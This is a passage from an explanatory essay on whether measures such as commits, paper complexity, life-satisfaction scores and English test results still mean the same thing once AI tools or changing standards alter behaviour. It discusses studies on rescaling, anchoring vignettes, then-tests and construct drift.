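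They compared two kinds of paper instead of two periods. In the regression's terms, T is 1 if the abstract shows statistical signs of language-model use and 0 if it does not. In all three archives, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without such signs and a lower chance among papers with them. The pattern was the same for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, where the criterion was the reviewers' scores.

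An editor who used complex prose as a rough sign of care would thus be misled specifically by papers written with a language model. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely instead on an author's reputation and institution, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to past reviews.

The researchers' evidence on the cause is weaker than that in the hiring studies. Scientists chose whether to use a language model, and those who did may have been in more of a hurry. After adopting one, they posted 36 to 60 percent more papers, depending on the archive. The criterion may have changed too, because a reviewer who recognizes machine-written prose may mark the paper down for that reason alone. The researchers state that they do not identify causes and that their data predate more advanced models. A stronger test would have reviewers judge each paper's methods and results from a summary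 in a uniform style, so that the paper's prose could not affect their judgment.

### Code written and software released

Employers who want to know how much a programmer produces often count *commits*, the batches of changes that she saves to a project. AI tools now write much of this code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that complete a whole task alone. With all of them in use, activity rose by very different amounts:

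| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

If releases had stayed proportional to commits, they would have risen to 2.8 times their earlier level. An employer who used the old ratio to forecast releases would expect more than twice as many as the developers delivered.

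Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort there. At zero, extra code could not replace any human effort, and at higher values it replaces more. With equal weights for the two inputs, a value of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

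where A is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited code it would reach only 1.26. Counting commits made more sense when writing code was a large part of the work than it does now that code is abundant and review is scarce.

These results are averages, so they show that the old regression line no longer fits, but they don't show whether its slope has changed. Developers with more commits may still release more software than those with fewer. In that case, commits would still rank colleagues correctly but would overstate how much the whole team had gained. To find out, a researcher would have to regress releases on commits separately for each period and compare the slopes.

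A release is also a proxy for benefit, since software only helps people if someone uses it. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Usage is also a questionable criterion because people have limited time for apps, so total usage might stay flat even if the apps had improved.

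### Life satisfaction and the decision to leave

For wellbeing, the outside outcome has to be something people do because they are unhappy. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022) reports that, among about 700,000 people in several countries, those who gave their feelings lower scores were more likely to later leave their neighborhood, partner or job, or to go to hospital. The relationship is nearly linear. Kaiser, Hennecke and Luhmann (2020), in *The interplay of domain-and life satisfaction in predicting life events*, likewise treated job changes and moves as steps people may take because they are dissatisfied. Long-running surveys record both satisfaction and such steps, so a researcher can check whether satisfaction still predicts them.

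Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that average happiness had not risen along with national income, although richer people are happier than poorer people at any given time. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) discusses two explanations. People's expectations may rise with their incomes, leaving them no happier. Or they may be happier but report it on a stricter scale, which is a form of *rescaling*.

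Charlie Harrison first looked for rescaling with a criterion test. He reasoned that if people had become happier than their answers suggested, those answers should have become worse at predicting who would leave a job or a partner. He found that the answers predicted this about as well as before, or slightly better, and took this as evidence against rescaling. After readers raised objections, he withdrew the analysis and developed a different method.

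One objection was that a stretched scale can make the slope steeper. Suppose the chance of divorce is 0.40 − h/100, where h is a person's actual satisfaction. At first people report h as it is, so each reported point lowers the chance of divorce by 1 percentage point. Then the scale stretches twofold, so that a reported 5 stands for an actual 10. Each reported point now lowers the chance of divorce by 2 percentage points. The slope has doubled, although the effect of actual satisfaction on divorce hasn't changed.

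With a curved relation, the result can be the opposite. The table gives the slope at a reported score of 5 for the straight line and for a curve on which the chance of divorce is 1/h:

| What a reported score of S means | Slope if the chance is 0.40 − h/100 | Slope if the chance is 1/h |
|---|---|---|
| h = S (no rescaling) | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| h = 2S (stretched scale) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| h = S + 5 (shifted scale) | −0.01 | −0.01 |

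Rescaling can thus double the slope, halve it, quarter it or leave it unchanged. If the true relation is a straight line, a stable slope is as consistent with a shifted scale as with an unchanged one, and a slightly steeper slope would be weak evidence of stretching. To interpret the slope, a researcher must know the shape of the relation between actual satisfaction and divorce, which nobody can observe.

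Leaving has also become easier. Divorce carries less stigma than it did in 1990, and employees may gain more by changing jobs. This can change the slope even if satisfaction matters as much as before. Researchers often model a yes-or-no outcome with a *logistic* curve, which is flat near 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle. Its slope is βp(1 − p), where p is the chance of leaving and β is the effect of satisfaction on the inclination to leave. With β = −0.2, each point of satisfaction lowers the chance of leaving by 0.95 percentage points when p is 5 percent and by 1.8 points when p is 10 percent. The slope nearly doubles although β is the same, so researchers should test for a change in β rather than in the slope.

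The same problem arises in the hiring studies. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half. That alone would probably have shrunk a slope in raw probabilities. Galdin and Silbert instead used a model in which the applicants for each job compete with one another, and its coefficients serve as β.

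Another objection is that resignations also depend on what other jobs are available. If other jobs have improved, an employee who is as satisfied as before has more reason to quit. AI could have a similar effect by making it easy to apply for fifty jobs in an evening. Mildly dissatisfied employees might then leave as readily as miserable ones, and job satisfaction would predict resignations less well even if everyone answered the survey as before.

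### Why an unchanged measure can fail the test

The most basic objection applies even with an ideal criterion. The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that prediction invariance and measurement invariance generally conflict. If two groups or periods differ in the average level of the construct, a measure that works the same way in both will usually give different regressions, so identical regressions usually mean that the measure has changed.

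The reason is that scores contain random error. Suppose a score X equals the actual level η plus an error that averages zero. The *reliability* ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. If κ is the average level in the population and both η and the error follow normal distributions, the expected level of someone with score X is

E(η | X) = ρX + (1 − ρ)κ.

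A satisfaction score is partly luck, so the best estimate of someone's true satisfaction lies between their score and the population average. If the scale has a reliability of 0.8 and the average is 6, someone who scores 8 has an expected true level of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. If people become more satisfied and the average rises to 7, while the scale works as before, the expected level for the same score rises to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8.

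The expected level of actual satisfaction at any given score has risen by 0.2, so the regression of any criterion on the score changes too. If each point of actual satisfaction lowers the chance of leaving a job by 2 percentage points, people with a given score are now 0.4 percentage points less likely to leave. With enough data, the researcher will find that c is not zero and may wrongly conclude that the scale has changed.

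The slope can mislead in the same way. In the regression of the criterion on the score, the slope equals the reliability ρ times the effect of the actual level. Suppose actual levels have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, which gives the reliability of 0.8. If AI makes people more alike and the variance of actual levels falls to 1, reliability falls to 0.5 and the slope falls by 37.5 percent, even though the questionnaire and the errors have not changed.

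A researcher can still use the test if she compares the intercept with what each explanation predicts, and not simply with zero. Suppose the average score has risen by 1 point, reliability is still 0.8, and each point of actual satisfaction still lowers the chance of leaving by 2 percentage points:

| Why the average score rose by 1 | Change in the chance of leaving at a given score |
|---|---|
| People are more satisfied by 1 point | −0.4 percentage points |
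| People are equally satisfied but answer 1 point higher | +1.6 percentage points |
| Satisfaction rose by 0.8, and people answer 0.2 points higher | 0 |

When people answer more generously, the chance of leaving at a given score rises, because a person who now reports an 8 would have reported a 7 before. The last row is a numerical example of Millsap's result. The regression is identical in both periods, so the measure passes the usual test of prediction invariance, but it passes only because a fifth of the increase is spurious.

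A more reliable measure reduces the conflict. At a reliability of 0.95, the level expected at a given score would rise by 0.05 instead of 0.2. Researchers therefore need an estimate of reliability in both periods before they interpret a small change in the intercept. A large change is easier to interpret. In the cover-letter data, the slope for five-star completion fell to zero. An unchanged signal could produce that only if almost all real differences between letters, or in how well freelancers did their jobs, had disappeared.

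### Harrison's life-events test

Millsap's problem arises because the error-prone score is the predictor. Harrison's later method uses the score as the outcome, where random error adds noise but does not bias the slope. He tests whether a major life event moves people's answers less than it used to. If the scale has stretched, so that each point covers a larger change in what is being measured, the same event should move answers by fewer points.

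Harrison used a German survey that asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. He had about 650,000 answers from 1991 to 2022. For each event he estimated

change in satisfaction since last year = θ × (event × period) + e,

with a separate θ for each five-year period. His preferred version also takes account of people's age and circumstances and of how common the event was among people of their age and region. He started with 13 events and kept the five that had data from the start and a statistically significant effect, always in the same direction, in every full period.

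Becoming unemployed, for example, lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points at first and by about 0.3 points later. The effects of finding a partner and of moving in together also shrank, though the evidence for finding a partner was weaker. The effects of separation and of a partner's death did not clearly change. Harrison expressed each effect as a share of its original size, gave more weight to more precise estimates, and found that the average effect had fallen by about 35 percent.

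If events affect actual satisfaction as much as they used to, each point on the scale now covers 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as much satisfaction as in the early 1990s. If a score of 0 also still means what it did then, a recent average of about 7.4 corresponds to roughly 11 on the old scale. That is above the scale's maximum of 10, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number. Harrison presents this correction as an additional exercise under stronger assumptions.

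The rescaling explanation depends on the assumption that the events matter as much to people as they did before. Moving in together may be a smaller step than it was in 1991, and unemployment may be easier to bear. Harrison considers rescaling more plausible because no obvious theory predicts that so many events would lose their force, but he accepts that he cannot rule out that they did. The fall persisted when he counted only the first time each event happened to a person, so people getting used to repeated events cannot fully explain it.

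The differences between events are harder to explain, because a stretched scale should shrink every effect by the same proportion, but only three of the five shrank. Those three carry 78 percent of the weight in the preferred average, although an unweighted average shows a similar pattern. Harrison attributes the exceptions to imprecise estimates. For a partner's death, the data are compatible with anything from a 37 percent fall to a 72 percent increase in the effect, so that event provides little evidence for or against rescaling.

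The same method could test a loneliness scale after the arrival of chatbots. People who move to a new city often become lonelier. If their scores now rise only half as much as they used to, each point on the scale may represent a larger increase in loneliness, or chatbots may have made moving less lonely. Comparing chatbot users with nonusers would help rule out a change in how everyone answers. But if the rise shrank only among users, the move may have made them less lonely than it would have before, or they may have changed their standard for being lonely.

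## Telling changed standards from changed lives

Invariance tests don't detect a change in a chatbot user's standards if it shifts all her answers about loneliness in proportion to the items' loadings. To detect such a change, a researcher can ask the user to rate something that has stayed the same, such as a written description of someone else's life, or to rate her own past again by her present standards.

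### Anchoring vignettes and calibration questions

An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an invented person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed the method in 2004 to make survey answers from different countries comparable. It can also make answers from different years comparable.

Suppose a city's survey includes this vignette: "Maria lives alone. Her daughter calls on Sundays, and few other people get in touch." Residents rate Maria's loneliness and their own from 0 to 10. Between two surveys, their average rating falls from 5.0 to 4.2 for themselves and from 6.0 to 5.2 for Maria. Maria's life is the same in both surveys, so residents now rate the same loneliness 0.8 points lower, which accounts for the whole fall in their own ratings.

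One vignette is enough if the scale has moved by the same amount everywhere. If it may also have stretched, the researcher needs two. Suppose the rating for a vignette about a mildly lonely person stays at 3, while the rating for one about a very lonely person falls from 8 to 6. The gap between them has shrunk from five points to three, so each new point equals 5/3 old points. Someone who now rates herself 4.2 would have answered 3 + (4.2 − 3) × 5/3 = 5.0 before. A more cautious version of the method uses only the order of the ratings, such as whether a respondent rates herself lonelier than the person in a vignette. It doesn't assume that the points are evenly spaced, but it misses smaller changes.

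The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale for the invented person as they use it for themselves. *Vignette equivalence* means that the description brings to mind the same level of loneliness in every group or period.

Chatbots could make both assumptions false. A reader in 2015 would have pictured Maria's evenings as silent, but a reader today may assume she talks to a chatbot and so rate her as less lonely. Adding that Maria doesn't use one would make her seem unusual, which she wasn't in 2015. A resident may also count her own chatbot as company but pity a stranger who has only a chatbot to talk to, in which case she would be judging Maria and herself by different standards.

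Vignettes can change results a great deal. In European survey data, 64 percent of Danes but 16 percent of French people called themselves very satisfied with their lives. When Viola Angelini and colleagues adjusted these answers with vignettes in 2014, the difference between the two countries disappeared.

Michael Plant, a philosopher at the Happier Lives Institute, does not trust this correction. One of the vignettes describes John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems and little money to spare, whose children and grandchildren visit regularly. About 30 percent of Germans rated John as satisfied or very satisfied, and about 30 percent as dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Plant thinks they more likely disagreed about how John's life was going than about what "satisfied" means, in which case vignette equivalence fails. His objection is weaker when the same people rate John in two different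 years, because the correction then only requires that each person's opinion of his life stay the same.

In 2023, the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues developed a related method that uses *calibration questions*, which have the same objective answer for everyone. For example, a researcher could show people a gray circle and ask how dark it is from 0 to 100. Someone who gives a medium gray an 80 may favor high numbers in general, and the researcher can adjust that person's wellbeing answers accordingly.

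Chatbots don't change how dark a circle looks, so a question about that is safer than a vignette in that respect. But it shows only how a person generally uses the numbers on a scale. Someone may rate grays as she did before and still have a new idea of what it means to be lonely. Benjamin and colleagues also designed their method to compare people with each other, and a researcher comparing different years would have to ask the calibration questions each time.

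### One research idea, rated twice

A fixed case can also help show whether an AI system has improved or its judges have become more generous. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher completed two surveys, usually about three weeks apart. In each survey, they rated six research ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times and served as a control, but the researchers didn't know it would return. They scored every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10.

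The overall ratings of the control idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means that everyone repeated their first rating exactly. By the study's estimate, a change of 4.4 points or less in one person's rating could be noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the researchers may have become a full point more generous, become slightly stricter, or not changed.

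The paper's title goes further than its data support. Low reliability does not show that standards drifted, because it would also occur if people kept a fixed standard but answered somewhat erratically. Drift would appear as a change in the average, which the study was too small to measure well. It would have needed a sample of about 200 researchers to detect a rise of 0.44 points four times out of five.

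Zhang, Wang and Chen also estimated how much each criterion counted toward the overall rating and found no significant change in these weights. That is some evidence against reprioritization, at least over a few weeks.

Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues tuned the AI system's evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the six AI ideas for the second. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second survey than in the first. But after they subtracted each researcher's change in rating for the control idea, the change was −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the tuning produced only transient gains.

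The interval includes both zero and 0.29, so the tuning may have had no effect, or it may have worked as well as the uncorrected ratings suggest. The study does show that those ratings are poor evidence of improvement, because the judges' rating of an unchanged idea rose by at least as much. Most of the uncertainty comes from the correction, since each researcher rated only one control idea. Averaging over four would have cut that noise roughly in half.

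The correction also assumes that whatever raised the rating of the control idea raised the ratings of the AI ideas equally. Familiarity might have raised the control idea's rating more, because everyone had seen that idea before, while on average only 2.8 of the six AI ideas in the second survey were repeats. A separate group of 24 researchers rated all seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. That estimate is too imprecise to exclude a familiarity effect as large as the supposed drift.

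### The then-test

A researcher can show people the same idea twice, but she cannot show them last year's loneliness. She can only ask them to remember it. George Howard, who introduced the term response shift, and his colleagues did this with the *then-test*. After a program, participants rate how they are now and also how they were before it, by the standards they have now. The researcher then calculates

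change in standards = recalled rating − original rating

change in the person = present rating − recalled rating.

Suppose a chatbot user rated her loneliness 5 out of 10 last year and rates it 5 again today. When asked to look back, she says last year was really a 7. By her present standards, she has become 2 points less lonely. Her original ratings don't show this because she now rates the same level of loneliness 2 points higher.

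The calculation assumes that she remembers perfectly how she felt. If she has forgotten, the error counts as a change in standards. She may also believe that the chatbot must have helped and infer that she was lonelier before.

In 1978, the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues reported that people left paraplegic by an accident rated their lives before it more highly than a comparison group rated their own past lives. The accident may have given them a new standard for a good life, or losing their old life may have made it seem better than it had felt at the time.

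### Prati and Senik's model

One way to deal with the memory problem is to measure the error over a period so short that standards can hardly have changed. The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik have built such a correction into a then-test for whole countries. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026), they treat a reported score as actual satisfaction, h, measured on a scale whose ends can move:

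reported score = (h − k)/d.

Here k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved since the base year, and d is how long the scale is compared with its original length. When people recall last year's satisfaction, they place it on this year's scale and, on average, put it too low by a memory bias of m:

recalled score = (h of last year − k)/d − m.

Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

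h of this year = h of last year + d × (reported score − recalled score − m).

Two averages cannot determine both k and d, so Prati and Senik work out two special cases. In a *shift*, both ends of the scale move by the same amount and d stays at 1:

h of this year = h of last year + reported score − recalled score − m.

In a *stretch*, the bottom stays where it was and the top moves:

h of this year = h of last year × reported score/(recalled score + m).

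Suppose average satisfaction is 7 in both years, but people now recall last year as 6.5. If their memory is perfect and the scale has shifted, this year's satisfaction is 7 + (7 − 6.5) = 7.5 on last year's scale. If the scale has stretched instead, it is 7 × 7/6.5 ≈ 7.54. If people's memories put the past 0.2 points too low, the correct recollection would have been 6.7, and the result under a shift falls to 7.3.

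Prati and Senik show that when life is improving, the true figure lies between the two versions, provided that the bottom of the scale has not fallen and the scale has not become shorter. The last row below breaks that condition:

| What happened to the scale | Bottom | Top | This year's satisfaction on last year's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shifted | 0.5 | 10.5 | 7.50 |
| It stretched upward | 0 | 10.8 | 7.54 |
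| It stretched in both directions | −1 | 11.3 | 7.62 |

Stretching in both directions may be common. Prati and Senik asked 1,627 Americans whether their ideas of the best and worst possible life had changed in five years. Forty-two percent said the best possible life had become better, 20 percent said it had become worse, and 38 percent saw no change. The most common combination was no change at either end (30 percent), followed by a better best life and a worse worst life (18 percent). The answers suggest that many people are aware of rescaling, although the question may have encouraged reports of change, since its only example was someone whose standard for a top income had risen.

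To estimate the memory bias, the same survey asked people to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall how they had stood at the time. On average they recalled a score 0.12 points too low, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.17. The model also uses this figure for recall over one year and five years, which assumes that the bias stays constant. Prati and Senik tested this assumption with income, comparing what people recalled with what they had reported at the time. Among 557 British respondents, the average error was about the same after one year as after two.

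Memory of past income is a weak stand-in for memory of past satisfaction, because people can work out what they earned from their job and payslips but have no such record of how satisfied they were. Prati and Senik (2024), in slides also called *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, report another check, in which respondents recalled their position five years earlier as 5.47 on average in one interview and 5.43 two weeks later. This shows that the recollections are stable but not that they are accurate, since people can repeat a false memory just as consistently.

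### The United States, the pandemic and Ukraine

The ladder question, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril first put to Americans in 1959, asks people where they stand between the worst possible life (0) and the best possible life (10). Surveys until 2008 also asked where they had stood five years before. Prati and Senik combined the answers into ten periods of five years. They applied the same method to shorter series from France, Germany and Ukraine:

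| Country and years | Reported average | Corrected for a shift | Corrected for a stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 → 7.11 | 6.59 → 12.68 | 6.59 → 17.21 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 → 6.72 | 6.72 → 6.61 | 6.72 → 6.61 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 → 7.69 | 7.30 → 6.71 | 7.30 → 6.71 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 → 4.67 | 4.66 → 2.66 | 4.66 → 3.26 |

The corrected figures can go above 10 because they extend the scale of a base year (1959–63 for the United States, 2016 for France, 2022 for Germany and 2018 for Ukraine).

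In the American data, reported satisfaction rose by only half a point, and that rise coincides with changes in the surveys. The corrected series roughly doubles under a shift and grows about 2.6-fold under a stretch, while income per person almost tripled. The satisfaction multiples are meaningful only if a 0 in 1959 stood for no satisfaction at all. Prati and Senik themselves advise against concluding that American happiness more than doubled.

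The size of the increase depends heavily on the estimate of memory bias. Each of the nine five-year steps subtracts this estimate, so any error in it is multiplied by nine. On average, Americans recalled their earlier satisfaction as 0.74 points lower than the surveys had recorded at the time. In the model, memory bias accounts for 0.12 points of this gap and rescaling for the rest. If memory bias accounted for all of it, the shift version would end at the reported average of 7.11.

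Prati and Senik found that the corrected series still rises with a bias of 0.6, five times their estimate of 0.12. Under a shift, however, it then reaches only about 8.4. Biases above 0.12 do occur. In data that the psychologist Farid Anvari collected in South Africa, people recalled a score about 0.45 points too low after just two weeks.

One entry in the American data also looks wrong. For 1998 the paper lists an average of 7.10 for the present and 5.70 for five years earlier, but gives the difference as 0.40 instead of 1.40. The corrected series uses 5.70. If the right figure were 6.70, the series would end at about 11.7 under a shift and 14.7 under a stretch, still a large increase in both cases.

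The method gives the opposite kind of correction for the pandemic. Reported satisfaction rose slightly in both France and Germany in 2020, the year of the first lockdowns, but the corrected figures fell. The French fall depends on the memory correction. People interviewed in 2020 rated both the present and the year before at 6.72, so without that correction the method would have shown no change in France.

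The German fall of 0.59 points is larger and does not depend on the size of the memory bias, as long as the bias is the same for both years. But all the German recollections come from a single survey in 2022. By then everyone knew 2020 as the year of lockdowns, so some respondents may have inferred how they must have felt instead of remembering it. Prati and Senik point out that anxiety and depression disorders rose by about 25 percent worldwide during the pandemic, which fits a real fall in wellbeing. However, the Long Island study found that measures of depression can shift too.

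The most striking case is Ukraine, where people reported the same satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as other Ukrainians had in 2018. But those interviewed in 2023 rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56, almost two points above their current rating. If their lives had not become worse, they would have to be remembering 2018 as about 1.9 points better than it felt at the time. That would be a very large error, and in the opposite direction from the American one, though war may well make people idealize the peace before it.

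### The hedonic treadmill

All these corrections assume that people's feelings changed and the scale hid the change. Easterlin instead argued that the American averages stayed flat because people's expectations rose, leaving them no more satisfied than before. Psychologists call this the *hedonic treadmill*.

Prati and Senik express the difference in two formulas. Let c be someone's circumstances, a her aspirations, h the satisfaction she feels and f the way she turns it into a number. Then

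hedonic treadmill: score = f(h(c, a))

rescaling: score = f(h(c), a).

A person's satisfaction score can stay at 7 while her income doubles if her aspirations also rise. Higher aspirations may reduce the satisfaction she feels, which is the treadmill effect, or they may lead her to give the same level of satisfaction a lower score, which is rescaling.

People's recollections of their past satisfaction are consistent with both accounts. Under rescaling, people remember being less satisfied and place that memory on today's scale. In Easterlin's explanation, they recall what they earned and how they lived, and judge that by what they want now. Someone who was content in a small apartment ten years ago may imagine living there today and give her old life a 5. Prati and Senik therefore grant that the two accounts are "observationally equivalent". They expect that both processes occur and that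 true satisfaction lies somewhere between the reported series and the corrected one.

Some of their evidence appears to favor the corrected series. In a German panel, events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.1 percent of the variation in reported changes in satisfaction, compared with 2.2 percent after correction for a shift and 1.5 percent after correction for a stretch. In a British panel of 990 people, correction raised the share from 2.8 percent to 10 or 11 percent. German parents' reported satisfaction fell after the birth of a child, but it rose after correction for a stretch.

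The treadmill account would also predict these results. The corrected change is the difference between two answers from the same interview, one about the present and one about the past. If people infer how satisfied they used to be from what has happened to them since, that difference will follow events closely. A new mother may sincerely believe that she was less happy before she had her child, whatever she said at the time.

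Predicting later behavior avoids part of this problem, because the outcome happens outside the interview. In the German panel, corrected changes in satisfaction predicted marriages and births in the following year better than reported changes did, and predicted the end of unemployment about equally well. The recollections therefore contain useful information, but it could concern either past feelings or past circumstances. A couple about to marry, for example, may look back on single life as worse because they remember feeling worse or because they remember their circumstances as worse.

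In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Kelsey O'Connor (2026), an economist who worked with Easterlin, presents the other side. Besides adaptation, O'Connor stresses social comparison: if satisfaction depends on having more than one's neighbors, a general rise in income cannot make everyone more satisfied. Growth may also bring harms, such as pollution, congestion and weaker social ties, that cancel its benefits. If these harms were the whole explanation, average satisfaction would really have stayed flat, with no change in aspirations or in the scale. But people would then have little reason to remember the past as worse than they reported at the time, so this explanation also requires a large memory bias.

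O'Connor also argues that evidence from a single country can be misleading. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell. By the largest of Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates, which cover up to 123 countries, growth would have to be one percentage point faster for about a century to raise average happiness by one point. These are reported scores, though, and rescaling could keep them flat in every country.

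Each account has implications that are hard to accept. If aspirations explain everything, Ukrainians really felt as satisfied with their lives during the invasion as they had in 2018. If rescaling explains everything, Americans' satisfaction in 2008 was at least 12 on a scale where 10 was the best life imaginable in 1959. Neither is impossible, but together they support Prati and Senik's guess that both accounts are partly right.

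For loneliness, removing the effect of aspirations may be a mistake. If loneliness is the gap between the company people have and the company they want, as in the Spanish lockdown study, then people who expect more from their friends because a chatbot replies instantly really are lonelier. A correction for rescaling would remove some of that loneliness from the measurement.

### The case for stable scales

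Plant and the Happier Lives Institute have argued that people's scales change little, and that researchers can treat scores from different years as comparable until better evidence appears. Plant reasons that people answering a survey want to be understood, so they use the scale as they expect others to use it. The obvious way is to space the points evenly and let 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best lives that are really possible. People would then change their scales only after experiencing something more extreme than they had thought possible, which few people do.

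Plant also notes that reported satisfaction usually recovers after a bereavement but stays low during long unemployment or disability. If people kept changing their scales in response to major events, reported satisfaction should recover after all of them. He finds it more plausible that the scale is stable and that people adapt to some misfortunes but not others.

Plant's last argument uses an earlier study by Prati and Senik. German respondents chose from nine small graphs, such as a flat line or a rise followed by a fall, the one that best matched the course of their satisfaction over the years. Their choices agreed well with what they had reported at the time. Plant reasons that people either kept the same scale and remembered well, or changed their scale and misremembered in just the way needed to hide the change, and the first explanation is much simpler.

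The argument from communication works well for people who answer in the same year but less well across decades. If everyone takes 10 to mean the best life that is really possible, and that life improves, then anyone who wants to be understood has to use 10 for a better life than before. The economist Angus Deaton made this point about the ladder question in 2008, calling the best possible life "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards". Chatbots could similarly raise the top of a scale that runs from no support to the best support imaginable.

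The uneven recovery from misfortunes is good evidence against the idea that every major event resets a person's scale. It is weak evidence about a slow shift in the scale across a whole population, such as the one Harrison inferred from the shrinking effects of life events. With the nine graphs, people can remember the shape of a curve correctly and still place all of it too low. Respondents in the American surveys did place the past lower, by 0.74 points on average. Plant acknowledges a related tension in the German study, which also found that people who are satisfied now recall having been more satisfied than they said they were at the time.

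Interviews provide another kind of evidence. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to investigate how people arrive at their answers. They argue against taking the scores at face value. Doing so requires the points on the scale to be evenly spaced and to mean the same thing to different people and at different times. Interviews can reveal what someone had in mind when she chose a 7, but not what she had in mind when she answered ten years ago, unless someone interviewed her then.

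The dispute matters in practice because the Happier Lives Institute ranks charities by their effects on life satisfaction. A forum post, *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, objects that the institute does this without correcting for rescaling. In its invented example, a program raises average satisfaction from 5 to 5.5, but participants later say their original 5 was really a 3, so the gain is 2.5 points instead of 0.5. The post concludes that the institute's estimates may be too low and proposes asking participants to rate their past satisfaction again.

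A comparison group can remove part of this problem. If everyone's standards rise because living conditions improve, both groups' ratings change equally, and the difference between the groups remains a fair estimate of the program's effect as long as the scale has only shifted. A comparison group does not help if the program itself changes its participants' standards, as therapy or a chatbot might. Both groups would then have to rate their past again. If only the program's participants rated their past lower than they had before, either their standards or their memories must have changed differently from those of the comparison group.

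Researchers are still working on better corrections. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *A changing wellbeing scale?* (2026), Harrison and Prati presented a new one, the V-LINE, in February 2026. It also assumes a linear relation between how people feel and the score they give.

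## When the concern itself changes

Corrections for rescaling help a score track the same concern from year to year, but they don't help if the concern changes while the measure stays the same. A typing test from 1985 still measures typing speed accurately, but an employer whose staff now dictate to their computers learns little from it.

### English tests and study with AI

Universities usually ask applicants who did not grow up with English for a score on a test such as TOEFL or IELTS. Applicants take the test without AI, but once admitted, many use AI to summarize articles, explain terms and revise essays. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, calls this problem *AI-mediated construct drift*. AI changes the language skills that study requires, while the test's tasks, scoring rules and interpretation are still based on unaided work.

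The use of a test score depends on a chain of inferences of the kind Kane described:

unaided test performance → proficiency in academic English → ability to communicate at university → admission or placement.

AI makes the whole chain somewhat less certain, especially the step from proficiency to communication at university. A good score still shows that an applicant can read and write English without help. Even a student who uses AI all day needs this ability to judge whether a translation is plausible or a revision has changed her meaning. But her work may now also depend on skills the test doesn't measure, such as noticing when an AI summary misreports an article. The step from proficiency to communication was uncertain even before AI. Gui cites a long-running study in which the relation between test scores and university grades varied by test and by discipline.

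Item statistics can miss this kind of drift because applicants with the same unaided proficiency still answer the items alike, so every loading and intercept can stay the same. Reliability and rater agreement can stay high, and scores can still correlate with other English tests. Gui points out that these checks compare the test with itself or with measures that share its assumptions about study. Regressing grades on scores might reveal the drift, but not if the university's exams also ban AI. Gui therefore recommends other criteria, such as written assignments for which the rules on AI are known.

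Gui's argument is conceptual and presents no new data. Gui describes construct drift as a hypothesis, which is true only if the way people study has changed and the new way requires different abilities.

The evidence that studying has changed is strong. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom. Ninety-four percent had used generative AI for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Sixty-one percent had used it to explain concepts and 49 percent to summarize an article, but only 12 percent had put AI-written text directly into an assignment. The survey does not show how much of each student's work involved AI, or whether students who had to pass an English test used it differently.

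There is less evidence about abilities. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants worked first alone and then with one of two language models. The highest estimate of the correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.64. If both abilities are normally distributed, then in a randomly chosen pair, the person who does better alone also does better with AI about 72 percent of the time. AI also helped weaker participants most and narrowed the gap in skill by roughly 59 percent. Using unaided scores to measure ability with AI would therefore rank some people wrongly and exaggerate many of the differences between them. However, none of the questions tested English, and both models date from 2024, so the study supports Gui only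 by analogy.

### Letting AI into the test

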